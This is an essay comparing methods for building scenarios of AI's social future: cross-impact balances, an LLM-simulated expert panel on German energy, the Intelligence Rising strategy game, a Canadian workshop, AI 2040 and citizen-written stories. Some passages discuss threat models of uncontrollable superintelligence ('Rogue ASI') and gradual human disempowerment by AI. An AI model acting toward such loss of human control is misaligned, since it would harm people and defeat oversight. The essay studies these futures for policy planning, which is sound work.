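Over the 10,000 runs, outcomes in line with net-zero emissions became more common towards 2050. In the chosen pathway, public acceptance rises by 2030, stays high until 2045 and then falls, while climate policy becomes strict only in 2045. This result is weaker evidence about politics than it appears, because Ross and Ross had told the stakeholders to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050. They also treated public acceptance and the strictness of policy as variables that change between periods according to fixed probabilities, so the late fall in acceptance and the late tightening of policy were both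 random draws. In the runs, public acceptance can affect the building of grids, but neither grids nor costs can affect public acceptance. This is a major limitation for studying social factors, because the method is meant to capture influence in both directions.

Ross and Ross say that the approach takes days where a conventional exercise takes months, and that it could help countries that can't afford expert panels. They kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts so that others can check the reasoning, and they allow human experts to step in at any stage. They don't report any comparison with a human panel. The five characters are also not independent sources, because one model plays them all. Even when they argue with one another, all five may share a mistaken view that the model has absorbed, such as how voters react to power lines.

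A simulated panel seems most useful for preparing to consult human experts. A team could run it with several different sets of simulated members, find which scores the scenarios depend on, and use its limited time with human experts on those scores.

### Futures that never settle

Cross-impact balances identify combinations of social and technical states that would last if nothing else changed. Societies are often in transition between such combinations, so a critic may reasonably ask why planners should consider only the stable ones.

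The analyst can also apply the method to inconsistent combinations, by switching every state that doesn't fit to the one with the highest score and repeating this until the states stop changing. Weimer-Jehle calls this succession. In the invented example with the original scores, fast growth with high trust and rivalry leads in one step to the racing world, because only trust has to change. Fast growth with high trust and agreement never settles. It turns into slow growth with high trust and rivalry, where none of the states fit, so all three switch. None of them fit in the new combination either, so all three switch back, and the cycle repeats forever. Four of the eight combinations end up in this cycle.

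The cycle between these extremes depends on the updating rule, so it is not enough to conclude that the world might swing between them. If only the state with the worst fit changes at each step, the cycle disappears and every combination settles into one of the two consistent ones. Weimer-Jehle points out that the choice of updating rule may affect the cycles but never affects which combinations are consistent. Before believing in a cycle, a team therefore has to ask whether voters, governments and AI companies would all react at the same time.

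Other researchers have added time explicitly. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) is one such attempt. The paper by Ross on disruptive drivers, also a preprint without peer review, goes further and compares four kinds of disturbance, with 500 runs of each (or of each version):

- a single large shock in 2030
- three different "worlds", each with its own table of scores
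- uncertainty about the scores, which grows over time
- ordinary random shocks, as a baseline

Ross took the variables and scores from the simulated panel on German energy. With those scores, most runs would soon reach the same favourable scenario of net-zero emissions, a strong grid and high investment. To see more of the intermediate steps, he allowed at most seven changes of state in each five-year period, so many periods end before the system has settled.

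High emissions in 2050 rarely appeared in most of the runs, but they did appear in 14 of the 500 runs with uncertain scores (2.8 per cent). This suggests that a team that trusts its central scores may miss an outcome that slightly different scores would allow. In the runs with a single large shock, 43 per cent of the periods ended in an inconsistent state, though the limit of seven changes must account for much of that.

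Ross is unusually frank about the limits of these figures. The three worlds differ in the size of their shocks as well as in their scores, so it is impossible to tell which caused a difference in results. Many of the settings are conventional or illustrative, and he did no full sensitivity analysis. The 2.8 per cent is a share of simulation runs, not the probability of high emissions. Running the simulation more times can't account for a factor that the panel left out. He describes the approach as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and objects to using it to judge policies as if it were a tested model of the economy.

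The timing problem may be worse for AI than for energy. If AI capabilities change a great deal within a year and laws take five years, society may not settle before the technology changes again. A consistent scenario for 2030 would then show which way things are being pushed, but the actual situation in 2030 might well be inconsistent.

### The missing study of AI

ZIRIUS, the institute where Weimer-Jehle developed the method, recommends it in *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* for topics where people know only qualitatively how things are connected and the connections are too complicated to work out in one's head. The social side of AI fits that description well. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a broader application, in which each variable is an entire global system.

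*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence use the wider family of cross-impact methods before especially important decisions, such as releasing a new model. It gives theoretical arguments that these methods improve accuracy, but found no empirical studies of whether they do.

As of October 2026, no published study seems to apply cross-impact balances to the future of AI as a whole. Other work shares some elements of the method. SBS's *2023/2024 Study on Future Societal Scenario for 2025–2040* (2025), for example, combines a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions over several rounds, with probabilistic modelling of AI and geopolitics. It forecasts a high probability that AI will cause unemployment of 40 to 50 per cent. A cross-impact balance would instead show which political and social conditions are consistent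 with unemployment on that scale.

The UK scenarios would be a practical place to start. Six axes with three states each would give 729 combinations and require 270 scores. Adding public sentiment as a seventh variable, also with three states, would raise these to 2,187 combinations and 378 scores, well within the method's usual range. Experts would have to judge how strongly wide adoption promotes public hostility and how strongly hostility restricts adoption. If wide adoption with a contented public were consistent in the tables of experts who otherwise disagree, there would be a good case for writing that scenario, which the current set lacks.

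## The case for letting players decide what governments and companies do

A cross-impact table can include a treaty between the great powers as a possible state and score each factor that favours it, but governments decide whether to sign partly by guessing what the others will do. Chinese leaders may accept a limit on training large models only if they expect the United States to keep to it, and American leaders may reason the same way about China. Some designers conclude that an exercise shouldn't set governance in advance. They give people the roles of presidents and company heads, let them respond to one another, and treat what happens as the scenario.

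There are also too many possible sequences of decisions to list them all and remove the implausible ones. If four teams each choose among three actions in each of six rounds, there are 81 possible combinations of actions per round and about 280 billion possible sequences over the whole game. A group can play through one sequence in an afternoon, but it learns only about that sequence.

### When role-play suits the question

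The game that became Intelligence Rising, probably the best-documented strategy game about AI, began as an experiment with role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, by its developers Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), traces the method to the war games that Prussian officers developed in the late eighteenth century. Later war games covered diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations, and businesses adopted the method to rehearse moves against competitors.

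The test of whether role-play is suitable comes from two earlier writers. According to Parson, it fits when the main outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, when nobody knows the options well, and when large organisations may have to work together. Armstrong adds the conditions that forecasters expect large changes and that the decision-makers are in conflict. A race between the United States and China to build advanced AI meets all of these conditions. Role-play is less suited to forecasting how many British hospitals will use AI to read scans, since that question meets few of the conditions and extending the trend would take less work.

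Some evidence suggests that role-play improves forecasts. Green, Graefe and Armstrong asked people to predict decisions in conflicts by imagining themselves in the other person's position, and experts did as badly as novices. When people acted out the roles and dealt with one another, their group decisions matched the real ones much more closely. Those conflicts had real decisions to compare with, but nobody can yet check a game about 2035 in this way.

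Taking a role also changes how people read evidence. In a 1961 experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck, people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they played. Avin and colleagues take this as a reason to use larger and more varied groups. What a player predicts during a game may therefore differ from their considered opinion.

### How an AI strategy game runs

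For the first two years, players chose their own roles and could take any action they had time to think of. A facilitator decided the outcome, sometimes using a random number generator. Roles ranged from defence ministers and arms manufacturers to health officials, campaign groups and the United Nations.

The developers then designed a more structured version for eight players. Two play the US president and secretary of defense, and two play their Chinese counterparts. The other four play the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the Chinese company Tencent. Each player gets one sheet about their character and another about their organisation, and tries to bring about a world that suits the character's goals. These goals can conflict within a team, as when a chief executive wants a product to sell but the head of AI research would prefer riskier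 basic research.

A game usually has four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In every turn, players negotiate, then choose secret and public actions. They can lobby a government, tax or break up a company, poach researchers, steal designs or sabotage a rival's systems. The facilitator works out the results and reports them either to the teams concerned or in a "world update" that everyone hears.

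The structured version also has rules for capability, including a technology tree that shows which advances must come before others and which products each technology allows a team to develop. Every turn, an organisation divides a limited amount of AI talent between research and products, and may use it openly or in secret. The team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. If, for illustration, a project succeeds when at least one die shows a six, one unit of talent has a 17 per cent chance of success, three have 42 per cent and six have 67 per cent. A team that concentrates its researchers will usually advance faster but may still fail, and when a team reports no progress, its rivals can't tell whether it rolled badly or is hiding its work.

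The game represents social consequences mostly through a number called "world chaos". It stands for global instability and covers various harms from AI, including the possibility that excitement about AI distracts governments from inequality or climate change. Players can easily track a single number, but it doesn't show whether the public is frightened or angry.

Players should act realistically without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening. If four teams each make one decision per turn for six turns, and each decision has a 10 per cent chance of being surprising, only about 8 per cent of games would contain no surprises. If players always chose the most likely action, no game would contain a surprise, which would be much less realistic.

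Afterwards, the facilitator reveals everything that was secret. Participants assess how well each role achieved its goals, say what surprised them, and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved an action.

### What players tend to do

By 2019, the developers had run more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. The free-form games covered many subjects, including espionage, unemployment, religion and new social movements, but they differed too much to show clear patterns, so the patterns come from a small number of structured games.

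In almost all of these exercises, players kept putting as many resources as they could into researching more advanced technology, even when the benefits were unclear and even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. Yet a good outcome for everybody often required cooperation on safety. Players reached agreements more easily when they began cooperating early or faced a common threat, such as a major accident or an unsafe system that was nearly finished. They sometimes excused earlier spying and sabotage once they saw such a threat.

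Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues later published lessons from Intelligence Rising, based on its facilitators' experiences. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a race generally develops in the game between technology companies, which emphasise safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Misinformation and bias cause trouble well before anyone has very powerful systems.

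The military attacks show why a game can be worth the effort. A player has to decide whether to attack or come second, and in the debrief the others can ask what would have changed that decision. The player might have held back if inspectors had been allowed into the rival's data centres, or might have attacked earlier. An axis with "rivalry" at one end gives a planner no way to work out when a government would rather attack than come second.

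The race is harder to interpret because the rules may encourage it, by giving players talent every turn and a tree of technologies to spend it on. Avin and colleagues raise a similar doubt about how players chose research. Players with too many options often chose at random or took the first acceptable one, which the developers attribute partly to the game's mechanics, although they think real decision-makers may face the same problem. One way to test the race would be to make teams also need public approval to stay in office, and see whether players still spend as much on research.

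### The Ottawa workshop of March 2025

Officials can also discuss scenarios without playing roles. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota set out the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios*, adapting them from a background paper that participants received beforehand.

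The organisers concentrated on three uncertainties. AI progress could stall, level off, continue fast, accelerate or become exponential by 2030. People might or might not be able to control AI systems reliably. The most advanced developers might be many, a few close competitors, or a single leader. These states give 30 combinations, from which the organisers selected five:

- **AI Stall:** AI is barely more capable than in 2026, but more reliable and very widely used.
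- **Precarious Precipice:** AI can do hours or days of expert work, and one breakthrough might lead to systems that match or surpass people at everything.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human abilities.
- **Hyperpower:** a single company or state controls the only superintelligence.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody can control the artificial superintelligence (ASI) that people have built.

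They favoured extreme futures because these are harder to deal with and governments tend to neglect them. They included controllable superintelligence, though they consider it highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are hoping for it. They left out futures in which AI stays at roughly human level because they assumed superintelligence would follow almost at once. This removed six of the 30 combinations, which readers who doubt the assumption might want included.

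Public attitudes, adoption and national politics were on a list of other variables that readers could add. But government policy affects the main variables too. The number of leading developers, for instance, depends partly on whether governments merge AI companies, break up monopolies or encourage firms to release their models.

Policy could even produce one of the levels of capability. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a variant of Precarious Precipice in which progress levels off because governments have jointly banned AI that matches or surpasses people. They think such a ban would be hard to maintain but could make the world prosperous and much safer than a natural plateau would. AI would be equally capable in both versions, but a planner would have to watch for a technical breakthrough if the plateau were natural and for a government breaking the agreement if it came from a ban.

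The report concludes that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 per cent chance would justify this because so much is at stake. Recommendations from the workshop include checks to stop one faction from taking control of advanced AI, and a worldwide ban on human-level AI and superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The report separates "no regrets" policies, such as retraining workers and monitoring incidents, from "necessary bets" that matter mainly in one scenario. Governments would normally prepare the bets and wait, but the authors think governments may need to carry out both kinds of policy as soon as possible.

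Participants could comment on a draft, but the final report does not necessarily reflect all their views, and the workshop's confidentiality rule prevents outsiders from learning who agreed. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the government of Canada consider* later said the exercise had concluded that governments must prepare now, but this does not establish that the 30 officials and experts agreed. The choice of extreme scenarios also does not show that they are likely, so the recommendation to prepare for them depends on the argument about stakes.

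### Fixing, varying or playing a policy

Suppose a government is considering requiring companies to have a licence to train very large AI models. Planners can hold policy fixed in the scenarios, as GO-Science does with UK policy, and test the licence against each one. But someone has to consider separately whether companies might respond by moving their training abroad.

For a hospital, or a small country that buys its AI from elsewhere, the licence can be a yes-or-no variable, set by whether the major powers require it. But that variable doesn't show how the rule came about or whether it would survive a change of government.

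In a game, the minister announces the licence in the second turn. A company might threaten to leave, a rival government might offer it cheap electricity, and by the fourth turn the minister may have exempted every major company. Officials learn about loopholes and reactions they might have missed in a written analysis. They can't easily learn how well the licence works, because the next group of players will differ in many ways besides the licence.

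Finding out would take many games. Suppose a race develops in 80 per cent of games without the licence and 60 per cent with it. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is 160 games in total, about five times the number of events the developers of Intelligence Rising had run by 2019.

Play is most useful when the other side's decision depends on what the planners decide. If others will decide the same way whatever the planners do, the planners can just treat those decisions as variables. A team can also combine these methods by first playing a few games to discover how companies might respond to a licence, then writing those responses into scenarios as states of a variable.

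### AI 2040: a future built around recommended decisions

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that treats policy in a fourth way. The group chose the decisions it thinks governments should make and worked out step by step what would follow. In its announcement, it describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

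Semafor reports that the group wants the two countries to cooperate on a temporary pause in research on the most advanced AI, to give the industry time to make development safer. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list and a positive vision.

Unlike a forecast, a recommended future can be good advice even if it never happens. If the two governments never sign an agreement, signing one could still have been the right choice. The plan is bad advice if its steps wouldn't work, or if no government could realistically be persuaded to take them. The group considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, discusses how the two countries might reach an agreement and which alternatives are most likely if they don't.

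According to Semafor, people who want faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right, the plan's ten-year delay would postpone large benefits for little reason. Kokotajlo answers that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the growth that AI could bring.

Someone who writes a plan decides what everyone in it does, so the governments cooperate when the plan requires it. A game could test that cooperation. One group could play Washington, another Beijing, and a third a company that owns a hidden data centre, with the agreement as a draft treaty. The benefit of cheating would depend on the treaty's terms. A small secret project gains little if both governments still have large, monitored stocks of computer chips, because they can catch up, but it might take the lead if they have scrapped their chips. Players with an interest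 in cheating may notice such differences sooner than writers who want the treaty to succeed.

For the same reason, a foreign ministry shouldn't use AI 2040 as its only picture of the 2030s. The ministry would be taking for granted the cooperation its diplomats are supposed to help bring about.

### Who plays, and who decides what happens

A session of *Intelligence Rising* usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, according to the game's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Successive cohorts of AI doctoral students have played it, as have people at leading AI laboratories. These groups know a lot about AI, but they may know much less about how a Chinese defence minister thinks. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about, but fewer understood the people who run technology companies and their laboratories.

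The designers rely on briefing sheets and facilitators to fill some of the gaps, and say the game works better when players already know about AI and the settings in which people make decisions about it. They also cite Duke and Geurts, who found that role-play can reduce groupthink in politics, where people otherwise discuss only the options that are easy to carry out. Playing an opponent may help a group of similar people to disagree, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

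A free-form game played in Cambridge shows most clearly how much the facilitator influences the outcome. Three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, while the facilitator determined both the progress of technology and the effects of the players' decisions. By 2035 in the game, developers had built artificial general intelligence, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. Unemployment had reached 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because of a universal basic income and other social services. Another facilitator might have decided that the same choices led to riots, so the game provides almost no evidence about how the public would react to mass unemployment, which is one of the main things a social scenario needs to explore.

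Avin and colleagues try to reduce this problem by following AI research to keep the facilitator's picture of the world up to date, and by using the debrief to expose personal biases and gaps in knowledge. The facilitator also leaves some decisions to the technology tree and dice. These rules make the assumptions about technology easier to inspect, but they help much less with assumptions about society. It would help to give two facilitators the same list of decisions, ask each what the public does next, and compare the answers.

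The eight-player version has no roles for the public, such as voters, trade unions or patients, so a president who ignores the unemployed faces consequences only if the facilitator imposes them. The designers admit that they concentrated on powerful people and neglected those on the margins, though they say role-play elsewhere has been good at building empathy with such groups. That seems right, and the early games did include campaign groups. But each added role makes a session longer or leaves everyone less time to speak.

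*Rehearsing the future* argues that tabletop exercises open foresight to classrooms, non-profit groups and start-ups, when it used to belong to armed forces and policy elites. This changes who can play, but not necessarily which roles are available. A classroom of students may still spend the afternoon as presidents and chief executives.

A workshop in Washington in July 2026 had a wider mix of participants. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how 46 leaders from AI companies, organised labour, civil society and international organisations examined two very different futures and worked backward to actions worth taking in 2026 in either case. Union representatives could say what workers would need in each future, but they couldn't call a strike halfway through and change what happened next, as they could in a game with a role for them. Leaders of organisations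 are also still a small and unusual part of the public.

Games about AI also tend to assume fast progress. Avin and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it makes better drama and partly because nobody can realistically play the politics of 2050 or 2100. They point out the bias in every debrief. Even so, a ministry that expects AI to spread over several decades will learn little from a game in which AI transforms the world within ten turns.

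Even 30 comparable games would miss some outcomes. An outcome that occurs in one game out of twenty on average has about a one-in-five chance of appearing in none of them. The designers value games largely for training and for producing futures that people would otherwise dismiss, so they don't depend on knowing how often an outcome occurs. They cite DeWeerd's 1974 finding that readers reject predictions that differ from their own, yet accept historical events that they would have called impossible beforehand.

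The designers can at least collect direct evidence about training. CSER surveys participants before and after each exercise, and facilitators observe them during play. The surveys can show, for example, that a player has become more worried about secret research. It is much harder to establish whether that player now has a more accurate view of what governments and companies will do.

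## The case that culture and public meaning cannot be set like a dial

When a facilitator tells the players of a strategy game that the public has turned against AI, they learn how people feel but not what people think has happened, which may matter more. Suppose a bank dismisses 500 clerks after a bad investment and tells reporters that AI now does their work. If the public believes this, unions may campaign against AI, but if it doesn't, the bank's managers will have to answer for the investment. Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that whether AI caused a layoff matters less than who or what the public holds responsible.

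On this view, people act on their interpretation of AI, and a scale from low to high doesn't record interpretations. Imagine two towns in which 30 per cent of residents trust AI. In the first, the rest think AI is taking their jobs, while in the second they think it is an overpriced gadget that doesn't work. A much better AI system would alarm the first town and might win over the second, so it could move trust in the two towns in opposite directions.

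*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that views also vary by place and by what people use AI for. Yet 99 of the papers it covers, nearly two-fifths, studied attitudes to AI in general.

A planner could add a second variable for people's reasons. That would distinguish the two towns, but a list of reasons drawn up in 2026 would leave out any that people develop later.

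### Jedlička's objection to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička challenges scenarios in which people lose control to AI gradually, without a sudden takeover. He focuses on two papers from 2025. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's paper describes moderate harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability, that accumulate and weaken institutions until society collapses. She compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. In the other paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could replace people in work, culture and government, and how institutions that no longer need people would gradually stop serving them.

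Jedlička credits both papers with taking society seriously but objects that the people in them hardly react. Both rely entirely on reinforcing loops, with no balancing loop in which people notice the danger and resist. He traces this to technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He also blames the papers' reliance on systems theory, which describes how the economy, culture and politics affect one another but explains little about groups that fight over their interests.

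Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider a revolt, but they assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Jedlička treats this as an omission, though the assumption may be their best answer to him. His leading precedent is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. They are good evidence that people resist, but he concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived, so they are much weaker evidence that resistance changes the outcome.

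### How reactions could change the course of AI

Jedlička therefore looks for social mechanisms, meaning recurring processes that could divert a gradual trend. The most basic is interpretation, which has larger effects once people organise. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. He sees early signs of this in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the American screenwriters' dispute of 2023. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

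Early decisions can also become hard to reverse, which economists call lock-in. Britain settled a long dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one track width displace more than twenty others. Jedlička expects something similar with AI. If companies release their models for anyone to download, or train them to follow a government's rules on speech, those choices may affect later models and laws.

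AI will also spread at different speeds under different institutions. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labour protections could soften job losses, and that China's government can control both the use of AI and much of what people hear about it. These are conjectures, but they give good reason to doubt scenarios that assume a single worldwide public mood.

His last mechanism concerns AI in close relationships. He cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children within days formed strong bonds with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People may become attached to AI systems that care for them and later defend those systems politically. But psychologists have described reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. A teenager whose AI tutor reports every missed lesson may grow up wanting to ban such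 systems. Heavy use of AI in childhood could therefore produce loyalty in some people and hostility in others.

### Expectations that change events

If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Forecasts of rapid AI progress can work the same way by attracting money and talent, as the RAND review of AGI forecasts observed.

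A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose voters become convinced that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and governments respond in 2028 by banning the training of larger models. In 2031 there is no superintelligence, and people laugh at the forecasters, even though their forecast may have been correct when they made it.

Jedlička builds his main proposal on this possibility. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a threshold such as the arrival of AGI or a runaway improvement in AI systems, and usually assume that social upheaval comes with it or after it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people expecting that threshold, perhaps years in advance. The reaction has to be strong enough to change the course of AI's development, use or governance, so ordinary protest or regulatory delay doesn't qualify. It may or may not prevent the technological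 singularity.

This means scenario writers have to assign dates to two events instead of one. A capability-led exercise such as the OECD's has no obvious place for a society that transforms itself in response to a capability AI doesn't yet have.

The timing of such an upheaval is very hard to predict, and Jedlička cites theories of thresholds to explain why. In a 1978 example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, one person in a crowd of 100 will start a riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Each new rioter brings in the next until all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, nobody joins and the first person riots alone.

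The two crowds have almost the same average threshold (49.5 and 49.51), so a survey of public anger would show no difference between them. This is perhaps the strongest argument against the idea that culture can be set like a dial, because it applies even if the planners have measured anger perfectly.

The weakness of Jedlička's proposal is that almost any course of events would fit it. He allows that disempowerment might proceed smoothly for years before unrest breaks out, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order. It would also be hard to tell whether a social singularity had occurred, since nobody can observe how AI would have developed without it. He admits that the paper "does not fully translate" its mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios, and he leaves later research to specify when each becomes decisive. For now, a team can use the mechanisms to question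 a draft scenario, asking at each step who would object, what they would think was going on, and whether they could organise.

### Causal layered analysis

Causal layered analysis, which the futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah introduced in 1998, offers a procedure for working with meanings. A team examines an issue at four levels. The first is the litany, which Inayatullah and Milojević describe as the official view of the future, which people often leave unquestioned. Below it are the social, economic and political causes that explain the litany. The third level is worldviews, the deeper assumptions that different groups bring to the issue. At the bottom are the myths and metaphors that give the issue its emotional force.

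The table shows one issue, AI and office jobs, at each of the four levels. The team reads the middle column downwards to find out what supports the usual account. It then chooses another myth and reads the right-hand column upwards to build a different future. The two myths come from *Patterns of Patterns II* (2023), which describes the possibility of general AI as the core myth for some contemporary thinkers and mentions "AI empowers workers" as an alternative. The other entries are invented.

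| Level | Usual account | Account built on another myth |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | Headlines count the jobs AI will eliminate | Headlines count the people who can do work they couldn't do before |
| Causes | Software is cheaper than staff, and few firms retrain clerks | Staff help to choose AI tools and share the savings |
| Worldview | Labour is a cost, and progress means needing less of it | Skill is worth keeping, and workers know where a tool helps |
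| Myth | People will build a machine that can do everything they can | AI empowers workers |

A "myth" in this sense is an assumption that people reason from without noticing, and it can be true. General AI, for example, may well be possible. *Culture in the Code* (2026) points out that people who expect AI to cause extinction and people who expect it to make humanity flourish both take it for granted that general AI is coming. A team that drew an axis from catastrophe to abundance would build that assumption into all of its scenarios. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), the belief that AI is inevitable also narrows the range of policies people consider, because it makes choices about where to use AI look like facts to accept.

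A team using this method risks changing the metaphor and assuming that it has changed the future. If software remains cheaper than staff, a firm can tell its clerks that AI empowers them and still dismiss them. *Patterns of Patterns* (2021) stresses that no level has priority and that the analyst moves back and forth between them. In this example, the team would have to explain why firms would start sharing their savings.

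It is also hard to tell when someone has found the right myth. Farrow (2019), in *To Augment Human Capacity*, also applied the method to AI and connected AI's origins to a human drive to extend people's abilities and gain an advantage. That would lead to different scenarios from the myth of a machine that can do everything, and the method has no test for choosing between the two myths. The idea of a myth is also hard to translate. *Myth in CLA* proposes splitting it into two Chinese terms, one meaning "core belief" and the other "heroic myth". Facilitators in Beijing and Brisbane may therefore get answers to different questions even if they think they are asking the same one.

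### When moral standards change

In 2010, Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding argued that new technology can change people's values, so planners should not judge every scenario by today's values, as they usually do. They proposed techno-moral scenarios, in which technology and morality develop together, and wrote one about medical nanotechnology and the rules for experiments on people.

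The approach has three steps. The first is to describe present moral beliefs and practices around the technology. The second is to introduce the technology and work out what people would argue about, drawing on arguments that recur in debates over new inventions. The third is to consider how the argument might plausibly end. The resulting standards become the starting point for the next round.

Many people today think, for example, that anyone in a legal dispute is entitled to a human judge. Suppose that in 2030 a city lets an AI system decide disputes over rent deposits in an hour, when the courts take a year. Lawyers object that a machine can't hear a tenant out, and tenants' groups answer that poor families can't wait a year for their money. By 2035 the city has settled on a right to a quick decision with reasons, and to a human judge only on appeal. By 2045 younger people find it odd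 that a family's savings once depended on which judge was on duty.

If the planners had used an axis for public acceptance of AI judges, this change would be a move from low to high. But people in 2045 no longer see the change as a loss, which is different from being more willing to accept one. They would judge a plan to bring back human judges quite differently from how the planners would.

The argument could also have ended the other way, with people valuing being heard by a human more as it became rarer. A team needs both versions, because a single story in which people come to approve of a technology can easily serve as an advertisement for it. A change in moral standards isn't necessarily an improvement, and a ministry may decide to defend a standard because the scenario shows how people could lose it.

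### Futures written by citizens and news workers

Researchers can ask people to write scenarios themselves instead of guessing what AI will mean to them, though this is less common than it sounds. *Scenarios in Computing Research*, by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, reviewed 59 computing papers from the past decade that used scenarios. In the largest group, 21 papers, participants mostly just rated or commented on scenarios, and in 19 of these only experts had written them.

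Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos have run three larger studies in which they paid people on the online panel Prolific to write a short story with characters and a plot.

| Subject | Stories analysed | Task |
|---|---|---|
| News | 119, by EU residents: 35 news consumers, 41 content creators, 43 technology developers | Risks of generative AI for news in five years |
| Personal chatbots | 106, by US residents | Good or bad effects on individuals and society, and why they matter to the writer |
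| Legal disputes | 100, by 25 citizens and 25 legal professionals in each of the EU and the US | How generative AI affects a legal dispute in five years |

In their news study, *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) developed their categories from the stories rather than from a fixed list. Two of them separately read 30 stories, noted every impact and agreed on a coding scheme. One of them then coded the rest, adding new codes as they came up. This produced ten themes, including labour, media quality, politics and well-being.

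All three groups worried about jobs, false news and a more divided society. Harm to well-being, such as addiction or online harassment, appeared mainly in stories by news consumers, and hacking came up mostly in those by technology developers. Content creators, among them journalists and copywriters, wrote in the most detail about problems with the quality of news, such as the blurring of journalism and advertising. Nobody mentioned the environmental harm AI causes, which is on several experts' lists. Kieslich and colleagues say this may be because the task directed people's attention to the news.

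When characters in the stories fought back against harmful AI, they often did so through protests or social movements. The researchers later asked the same people what could be done about the risks. The participants suggested regulation, ethical guidelines and public education, but the researchers recorded no mention of protest. A questionnaire alone would have left out this reaction, which Jedlička also finds missing from expert scenarios.

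A single attitude score can hide the difference between what people expect chatbots to do for individuals and what they expect them to do for society. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) found benefits for individuals in 47 stories and harms to individuals in 40, but benefits for society in only 5 and harms to society in 26. People could imagine a chatbot helping someone through a depression much more easily than one improving the country. The study was too small to support firm conclusions about differences between groups. White participants were more likely to describe harms (59 per cent against 44 per cent), but Kieslich and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

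For the legal study, *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) counted how many of five risk categories and four benefit categories appeared in each story. The table gives the totals for each group of 25.

| Writers | Risks | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| EU citizens | 23 | 14 |
| EU legal professionals | 30 | 23 |
| US citizens | 27 | 27 |
| US legal professionals | 21 | 25 |

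EU lawyers described more benefits and more risks than EU citizens did, and the two groups feared different things. Citizens stressed the loss of human contact, whereas lawyers were more concerned about bias and injustice. Professionals also saw uses that citizens didn't, such as managing cases inside a law firm, which appeared in 12 of their 50 stories and none of the citizens'. A planner who subtracted risks from benefits to get one optimism score would miss these differences, because the two European groups would look much alike, at −9 and −7.

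Each group had only 25 stories, so these are hints about how the groups differ, and Kieslich and colleagues present them that way. Participants in all three studies came from an online panel, and those in the news study were mostly white and well educated. Some participants had also used AI to write their stories. In the legal study, 19 people withdrew theirs after the researchers asked whether AI had written them.

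The coding also loses the order of events. In many of the news stories, falling income pushes a newsroom to publish unchecked AI text, the news gets worse, and readers stop trusting any of it. The codes record job pressure, poor quality and distrust as three separate items. The order is probably the most useful part for a scenario writer, so the stories are worth going back to.

### Worldviews as settings in a model

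Modellers can reply that culture can be coded if they code whole worldviews instead of a single attitude. Marjolein van Asselt and Jan Rotmans did this in the 1990s for models of global environmental change. They borrowed three outlooks from cultural theory, a school of thought begun by the anthropologist Mary Douglas. Individualists think nature is robust and trust markets to adapt. Hierarchists think it is robust within limits and want experts to set those limits. Egalitarians think it is fragile and want to prevent damage before it happens.

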